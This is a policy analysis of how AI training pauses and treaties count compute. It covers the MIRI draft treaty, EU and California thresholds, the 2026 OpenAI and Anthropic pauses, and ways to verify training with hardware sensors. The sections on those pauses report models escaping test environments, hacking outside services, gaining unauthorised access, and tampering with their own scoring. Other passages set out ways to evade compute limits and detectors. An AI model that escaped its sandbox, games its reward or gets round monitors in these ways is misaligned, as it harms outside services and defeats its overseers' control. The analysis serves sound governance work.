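Deliberate avoidance of the EU threshold would be hard to recognise from outside. Developers do reinforcement learning after pre-training because it improves their models, and companies adapt published models because it is cheaper than starting again. A developer that stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 might have been avoiding the threshold, or it might have run out of money or data. Public estimates are also too rough to distinguish 9.5 × 10^24 from 1.05 × 10^25. The AI Office can request a provider's technical documentation even below the threshold, so it is better placed than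 outsiders to notice an unusual number of models just under 10^25. It would probably also need internal planning documents to establish a motive.

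## How proposed and actual pauses have treated post-training

Lawmakers did not write any of these counting rules to stop training. Since 2023, campaigners and researchers have published proposals that would stop it, but few deal with post-training separately. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted part of their own training for several weeks. When they described their pauses in August, reinforcement learning was the only kind of training that either company specifically said it had stopped.

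### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known early proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time. The letter has no compute threshold and no test for which systems are more powerful.

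On a literal reading of the Future of Life Institute letter, OpenAI could not have kept improving GPT-4 itself, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are also training. But the signatories probably had new and larger models in mind. They endorsed an earlier OpenAI statement about limiting the growth of compute "used for creating new models", and the letter's title refers to giant experiments.

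In 2023 the two readings hardly differed in practice, because post-training usually used little compute. They would differ greatly now. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, a ban on training stronger systems would have stopped all of these models, while a ban on new large pre-training runs would have allowed them once GPT-4o existed.

### The MIRI draft and its lower limit for post-training

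The most detailed treatment of post-training is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

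The draft has three thresholds:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a training run needs advance approval.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the treaty prohibits any post-training run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it prohibits any training run.

The highest threshold is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose it because they expect models below that level to be safe with current algorithms, and to leave a margin in case algorithms improve.

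The lower limit for post-training is mainly about models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using weights they have already downloaded, but they could stop large modifications, which need many chips. The treaty would therefore let people keep running existing models but limit how much further anyone could train them. The notes on this article give a reason for having a separate limit, but not for setting it at a tenth of the main one.

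The draft's unusual definition of post-training covers any training run after a model's pre-training and any training of a model created before the treaty takes effect. A company therefore could not take a published model, continue pre-training it on general text and claim the higher limit. The disguised retraining that worried Pistillo and Villalobos would count as post-training, whatever the developer called it.

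R1 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro illustrate how strict the 10^23 FLOP limit is. Suppose their base models had existed when the treaty took effect. The treaty would have prohibited the first phase of R1's reinforcement learning, which used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP on the chip-hour estimate. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning probably used 3 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which the treaty would have allowed with approval, though discarded rollouts and graders could bring the total close to 10^23.

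To get approval, the developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. For a run like Xiaomi's, the inspectors and the list would therefore matter more than the 10^23 limit.

### How the draft counts

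The two prohibitions apply to each training run, which makes this a per-run rule with a lower threshold for later runs. The draft contains no instruction to add runs together, although its summary describes the limit as one on "total training FLOP". Some combinations come out oddly:

| Training of a new model | Total | Result under the draft's articles |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run of 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval |
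| Pre-training with 5 × 10^23, then one reinforcement-learning run of 2 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 | The second run is prohibited |
| Pre-training with 9 × 10^23, then two reinforcement-learning runs of 9 × 10^22 | 1.08 × 10^24 | Allowed with approval of each run |

The second row follows from the definitions but may not be what the drafters intended, since they wrote in their notes that the post-training limit is for models that predate the treaty. A developer might also try to classify early reinforcement learning as pre-training. The draft allows this when the reinforcement learning comes before any adaptation to a particular task or field.

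Splitting a large run into pieces would be hard to hide if each piece exceeded 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors would have to approve every one. Smaller runs would not have to be reported. To back up its thresholds, the draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, they would perform 10^23 in about ten weeks. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore do a prohibited amount of post-training in ten or eleven unreported runs, unless the authorities counted them as one.

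The draft names reinforcement learning as a kind of training run but doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate and score rollouts counts towards the total. Developers must count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Training in 8-bit therefore doesn't lower the count, and training in 32-bit would presumably raise it, unlike in the EU.

The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but after 30 days the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The body could also authorise exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including some runs above 10^24.

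Scher and colleagues don't expect compute limits to be enough. They say a new method of using fine-tuning or inference (running a trained model) much more effectively could undermine the treaty with little warning, so they also want to prohibit research into more capable general AI. That prohibition covers new post-training methods at any scale, but not techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts.

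### Other proposals with numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti, and Aguirre, specify thresholds. The other four deal mainly with verification.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Prohibits post-training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
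| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No separate limit | No threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| Miotti | 10^27 | No separate limit | 10^25, with some regulation of post-training |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | No separate limit | 10^25 |

The Miotti figures appear to come from *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence that Andrea Miotti co-wrote. The plan would regulate post-training but sets no separate level at which post-training becomes illegal. The other two proposals have no provision on post-training, so their effect on it depends on whether "training" means one run or everything done to a model. The 2023 executive order has the same ambiguity.

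People who draft treaties have long disagreed about which compute to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that some would count only pre-training, while others would add later improvements and the compute used to run the model. It also reports that the campaign group PauseAI includes a model's number of parameters in its threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning normally leave that number unchanged, so a limit on parameters would treat a model the same before and after post-training, however much it had improved.

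### A pause measured by share of compute

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests several ways for the US government to slow the leading AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, enforced by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any other chips idle. This rule avoids the question of which compute to count.

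Under such a rule, nobody needs to define post-training, because a company would have no compute for any training. The model's size and previous training also make no difference.

Reinforcement learning is difficult to restrict during a pause because it consists largely of inference. A company could pay an outside firm to generate rollouts with its model, count this as serving a customer, and buy back the scored results. It could also save conversations with real customers and train on them after the pause. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, and that auditors inside each company check that they comply. It concedes that companies might still generate data before the pause and store it for later.

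As a less drastic option, the group suggests reserving at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. The remaining 5 percent could go to any mix of pre-training, post-training and experiments. Publication would discourage a company from disguising capabilities research as safety work, since competitors would get the results too. The percentages are examples for discussion, and the group describes all its proposals as tentative.

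### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's pauses followed an accident in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra, which it suspected could carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes three measures. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models on its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment", and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning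 run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

The first measure alone would have interrupted some reinforcement learning. A model that learns by writing and running programs can't produce rollouts if it isn't allowed to run code, so OpenAI could stop this kind of training before any weights changed.

OpenAI didn't define any of these measures by an amount of compute. "Largest planned" is relative to the company's own schedule, so outsiders who haven't seen it can't tell how large the run is. The announcement doesn't mention a halt to pre-training. The closest thing to a threshold is in the new monitoring rules, which apply to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models of "Sol capability or higher". Sol is an earlier OpenAI model, so the rules use a known system as the reference point, much as the 2023 letter used GPT-4.

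The two-week pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it, but a significant number of projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, nearly the reverse of what it had done in August, when it allowed small runs and stopped the largest. This makes sense if it cared more about where a run took place and with what safeguards than about its size.

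In the same post, OpenAI described the two-week pause more loosely, as covering "certain frontier training", including some for Astra. It didn't specify which kinds of training, so the pause may have included more than reinforcement learning.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic also reviewed its training after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused training of unreleased models in "higher-risk" reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules a model practises with. The company used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to escape or probe an environment.

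By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused, either until someone could review them by hand or until an improved classifier was ready. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also describes a pause in outside cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic had since lifted.

Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's because it applied only to particular environments, so a model could continue reinforcement learning in the others. Anthropic also gave no compute figure and did not mention stopping pre-training. It did not say what share of its reinforcement learning it had paused, so it is hard to judge how much the pause slowed the company down.

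Earlier, in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks or scoring rules that a model could cheat, and restored them only after repairs. The company later deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model attacked computer systems and tampered with its own scoring, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The training environments had a large effect on how dangerous the model became, and a count of operations would not have revealed this.

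Neither company stopped all its training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the August announcements, still calls the pauses substantial, because both companies halted the parts of their work they could not trust. A pause that met PauseAI's standard would be far broader and longer. The commentary says that pausing risky environments was plausibly much more expensive for Anthropic than pausing evaluations.

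### What "pacing" would slow down

By then, many people in the industry were talking about "pacing" rather than pausing. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that society may need "the option to buy time" (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They therefore did not need to say which training a pause would cover. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed.

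Anthropic's chief executive used a similar standard in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). That would include improvements from post-training as much as from pre-training, but it is a goal that doesn't specify which runs to cancel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he does not mean halting training. His steps are outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries (including limits on the rate of unchecked progress), and finally global coordination.

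In November, Amodei followed this with principles for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi counts five central elements, which Amodei presents as a minimum.

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the industry, and wants industry-wide pacing to be "legible and verifiable". Its August pause would not meet that standard, because only Anthropic knows which environments it classed as higher-risk. The evaluators in Amodei's first step could help, since they would examine training pipelines as well as finished models, but they would still need a written rule to check the training against.

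## Testing each counting rule as part of a pause definition

Lawmakers designed their counting rules to sort models into classes. Once a model passes 10^26 operations, it stays in the upper class, and its developer takes on certain duties. A pause definition has to limit further training, especially of models already above that threshold.

### How much more training each rule allows

Suppose a developer has already used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model when a pause begins. If the pause bans training beyond a cumulative threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it forbids any further training of that model, even a short fine-tuning run to fix a fault. If the threshold only classifies models, as in SB 53, further training is still allowed, because the model is already above the threshold and stays in the same class.

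For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU's one-third rule would put the limit at about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than California's threshold for an entire frontier model, and it applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. SB 1047's figure would allow any run under 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 6 percent of the model's training compute so far. A per-run limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow repeated runs of that size, and five of them would double the model's total training compute.

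Nobody chose these numbers with a pause in mind, and a treaty or law could set lower ones. The counting method matters more, because some methods have gaps that a lower number wouldn't close.

### Seven tests

A pause definition should limit the further training of existing models. Its result should not depend on how a developer divides the training or who owns the model, and it should count rollouts. Developers should know before a run starts whether it may go ahead, and outsiders should be able to check. The definition should allow small repairs, since models in use will sometimes need them.

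| Test | Cumulative ban at 10^26 | Per-run limit of 10^26 | SB 1047's fixed figure | EU's one-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits existing models | Yes, completely | Only runs above 10^26 | Only runs of 3 × 10^25 or more | Only for other companies |
| Resists splitting | Yes | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Resists a change of owner | Yes, if the total follows the weights | No, there is no running total | Probably not | No |
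| Counts rollouts | Probably, in SB 53's wording | Not specified | Not specified | Very probably, if the original model has systemic risk |
| Gives an answer before the run | Yes | Yes, if the developer can forecast the run's size | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the base model's compute is also known |
| What outsiders must measure | Whether any training takes place | The size of each run | The size of each run | The size of the run and of the original training |
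| Leaves room for small repairs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Better wording could fix how any of these rules handles rollouts. Splitting is harder to prevent, because a rule without a running total can't limit a developer that is willing to stop and start again. Ten runs just under SB 1047's figure would add almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP to the example model. Under the EU rule, if each new owner may add a third of the compute already used on the model it received, three owners in a row could bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

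The cumulative ban does best on most of the tests, but its main weakness is that it allows no repairs. That might be acceptable for a pause of a few weeks, since a developer can often wait to fix a faulty model or restrict access to it. A pause of a year or more would probably need some exception for repairs.

### Why new training needs its own meter

An exception for small amounts of training requires a way to measure them. Estimates of a model's total compute are too uncertain to measure them by comparing totals before and after training. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the reported figure. For a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that margin is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in either direction, five times the largest single run that SB 1047's figure would allow. A developer could do several such runs, and both its old and its new estimate could still be within the margin.

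If the developer meters the new training separately, the same 30 percent error on a run of 3 × 10^25 is only 9 × 10^24. Separate metering also means nobody has to reconstruct how much compute went into a years-old base model, or decide which of several products came from it.

A relative limit would bring back the uncertainty about a model's total compute. If the example model's true total is between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10^26, a third of it is between 1.2 and 2.2 × 10^26.

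A meter also helps a developer be certain in advance that a run will stay within a fixed limit. The compute for reinforcement learning is hard to forecast because it depends on how long the rollouts get and how many the developer discards. But the developer doesn't need an accurate forecast if the software stops the run at the limit.

### An allowance from a set date

These considerations suggest combining parts of several rules. The sum of later training comes from SB 53, the fixed number from SB 1047 and the list of operations from the EU guidelines. The MIRI draft treaty contributes the set date, after which any training of an older model falls under a separate limit. For a model above the line when the pause begins, the combined rule is:

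a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ A

Each a is the compute used by a run that takes place after the set date and starts from the model's weights or a modified copy of them. A is the single allowance for the model and all its copies. Affiliated companies share it, and a company that buys the weights gets only the unused part. Models still below the line would have an ordinary cumulative limit of 10^26, so that a developer couldn't train a replacement.

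To choose A, we can use the two best-documented cases of post-training to roughly estimate how much compute different jobs would take on the example model. We assume that the model has a trillion active parameters and that its 5 × 10^26 FLOP went into training on about 83 trillion tokens.

| Work on the example model | FLOP | Share of its training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for R1 | 8 × 10^22 | 0.015% |
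| Reinforcement learning on about 100 billion tokens, the estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 8 × 10^23 | 0.16% |
| A run at SB 1047's limit | 3 × 10^25 | 6% |

An allowance of 10^24 would cover about a dozen fine-tuning jobs of that size, which seems generous for repairs. But it would also cover the reinforcement learning that clearly made Xiaomi's model better at programming. An allowance of 10^23 would cover one of the fine-tuning jobs or an eighth of the reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft's limit for post-training is also 10^23, but this allowance would apply to all runs together.

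So no value of A both permits every repair and prevents every improvement. A low allowance with a procedure for approving further repairs would come closest. Renewing the allowance every month would be simpler, but the model could then keep improving at a controlled rate, so the rule would pace improvement rather than pause it.

A fixed allowance is also proportionally stricter for larger models, which is why the European Commission chose a relative limit. Being stricter on the largest models is easier to defend in a pause.

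The sum works poorly for published weights because thousands of unrelated people may be training copies of the same model, and none of them can know how much compute the others have used. Each independent group would need its own allowance, perhaps with New York's definition of a person to cover groups that act in concert.

### EU exclusions that would become gaps

The EU's list is more specific about which operations count than any law now in force in the United States. However, the Commission wrote its exclusions for a law concerned with how capable a model is likely to be, and several of them would let a developer get around a pause.

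**Public synthetic data.** A developer with a compute allowance could greatly reduce its counted compute by publishing its rollouts. If it trains on one in ten, each token it keeps takes about 20P operations to generate, including the discarded tokens, and 6P for the weight update, where P is the number of active parameters. Publishing the rollouts would reduce the count from 26P to 6P, so the same allowance would allow more than four times as much training. A pause should count all the compute a developer uses to generate data for its own training, whether or not it publishes the data.

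**Distillation.** Since the paused model's training doesn't count, a developer could use that model to write training data for a new model that stays under 10^26. It could repeat this with a better recipe each time, without changing the paused model. One remedy would be to count towards the allowance any training that the developer or an affiliate does on the paused model's output.

**Reward models.** A developer could keep improving a reward model without using any of its allowance, and then get more from the little reinforcement learning it may still do. If the reward model starts from the paused model's weights, the combined rule would count its training as training of a modified copy, unless the EU exclusion applied. The rule would not count the training of a reward model built on a smaller model.

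**Failed and exploratory runs.** The EU doesn't count runs that inform developers but contribute nothing to the final model, but what developers learn from those runs can undermine a pause. A developer could try a hundred versions of a training run on the paused model, discard all the weights, and use its compute allowance to repeat the version that worked best. Counting every run that changes the weights, including runs the developer throws away, would prevent this. It would also restrict some safety research, which often involves training a model to misbehave and would need an exemption.

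The remaining exclusions are less of a problem. Evaluations and red-teaming should stay outside the count as long as the developer doesn't train on the results, because a pause is a good time to do more of them. Recomputing activations doesn't improve the model, but a meter that measures chip activity can't easily separate it from other work, so it might be simpler to count the recomputation and make the allowance slightly larger.

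### Checking the meter from outside

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the American and European thresholds depend on the figures companies report. No regulator has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or that a company has disclosed all its training runs.

Recent experiments suggest that outsiders could at least detect training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a classifier to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to the model or its data. The classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases.

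These readings come from the chip's own software, so a data centre's owner could falsify them unless the hardware prevents it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) avoided this problem by measuring a single chip's power draw with an external probe. A classifier using these measurements distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. The weight-update step was the clearest sign of training.

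Cloud companies could use such a classifier to find a training run that a customer has split among several of them. Each company would check its own chips, and a regulator would add up the results. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this defence fails unless every company's detection is reliable.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case. It spends most of its running time generating rollouts, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a technical report on post-training. Generating rollouts is inference, so even a perfect classifier would label most of that time as inference. Rahman and Tajdari list supervised, distributed and low-rank training among their test runs, but no separate category for reinforcement learning.

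*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check approved inference, in which an inspector reviews the code while recording the chip's power draw and later checks only that the power draw still matches the recording. This could reveal a switch from inference to weight updates, but probably not a switch from serving customers to generating rollouts with the same model, because the computation is nearly identical. An auditor has to know where the generated text goes to tell those two uses apart. Some simple detection methods are also easy to fool, according to the paper, for example by running training 20 percent slower so that it resembles inference.

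Detectors also raise false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested detectors on five loads that weren't training but had the same power pattern, including inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. The detectors classified all five as training. Some detectors were also less reliable on asynchronous training, where parts of the system don't work in step. Reinforcement learning often runs this way, with some chips generating rollouts while others update the weights.

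All these methods show whether a chip is training. That is enough for a total ban, under which any training is a violation. Under an allowance, inspectors must also determine how much training took place. Outside measurements can confirm the number of chips and the hours, but utilisation and the purpose of the inference must come from the developer's records. An allowance therefore requires auditors inside the company, while inspectors could check a total ban largely with sensors.

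They would also have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden data centres becomes unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 10 to 35 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in three to twelve days. A site too small for satellites to spot reliably could therefore use up the whole allowance in less than two weeks if it had a copy of the weights.

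Records of chip sales help more than satellites here. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only 15 percent. If an agreement also tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Small runs with large effects

Even a perfectly accurate compute count would measure only the amount of training, and small training runs can have large effects. So a critic could reasonably ask why a pause shouldn't limit capabilities directly.

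Nobody can test a model before training it, which is also the difficulty for Scher and colleagues. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that evaluations can't cover every risk an advanced system might pose, so it uses compute instead of evaluations as the main threshold for a pause.

A pause can still use evaluations after a run has started. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors could ask for copies of a model during training and order a stop if the model showed worrying abilities. Compute would then set the upper limit on what a developer may do, and testing could lower it.

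This also partly answers the earlier concern about imposing a heavy duty based on a crude measure. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators can base precautionary measures on compute, as long as they can lift those measures later if they prove unnecessary. A pause with regular reviews could meet that condition. But an allowance can't stop someone from removing safeguards with a tiny amount of training, so other rules have to address that.

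### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. At that rate, the same allowance would be equivalent to about 1.7 times as much compute after six months, nine times as much after two years, and almost 60,000 times as much after ten years.

A single discovery can reduce the compute needed faster than the trend does. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven at once. These figures come mainly from pre-training, and it isn't clear that post-training improves at the same rate. Large-scale reinforcement learning might improve faster because it is much newer.

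*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, but acknowledges that this doesn't settle how an expert panel would choose new thresholds. One option is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure, and developers and regulators could keep disputing the adjustment.

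Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research, as their treaty would, is normally a bad idea. They argue that without this restriction, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous training, and that governments could hardly monitor those computers and shouldn't want to. A pause of a few months with a low compute allowance probably doesn't need to restrict research, but compute limits alone would clearly fail in a pause that lasts decades.

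### More inference instead of more training

A developer that can't train its model further can run it longer on each problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within certain limits, using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute usually gives the same performance as using about 100 times as much training compute. The range is wider for mathematics and programming. A paused model's results could therefore keep improving without any change to its weights.

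They recommend including inference when calculating compute thresholds, which would be hard to combine with an allowance. The example model needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so serving a trillion tokens a day would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, twice the larger allowance considered above. Counting inference would in effect shut the product down on the first day.

A pause on training can allow some extra compute for answering questions, because that compute is needed again for every answer. Using 1,000 times as much may make sense for a few important problems, but hardly for millions of customers. Training improves all later answers, so it is reasonable to limit it separately.

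That reply depends on what the paused model can already do. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could automate much of AI research. They argue that after that point governments would have to control inference too, and they expect this to be more invasive. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute-threshold regimes it reviewed imposes obligations on inference, so governments would have little existing law to build on.
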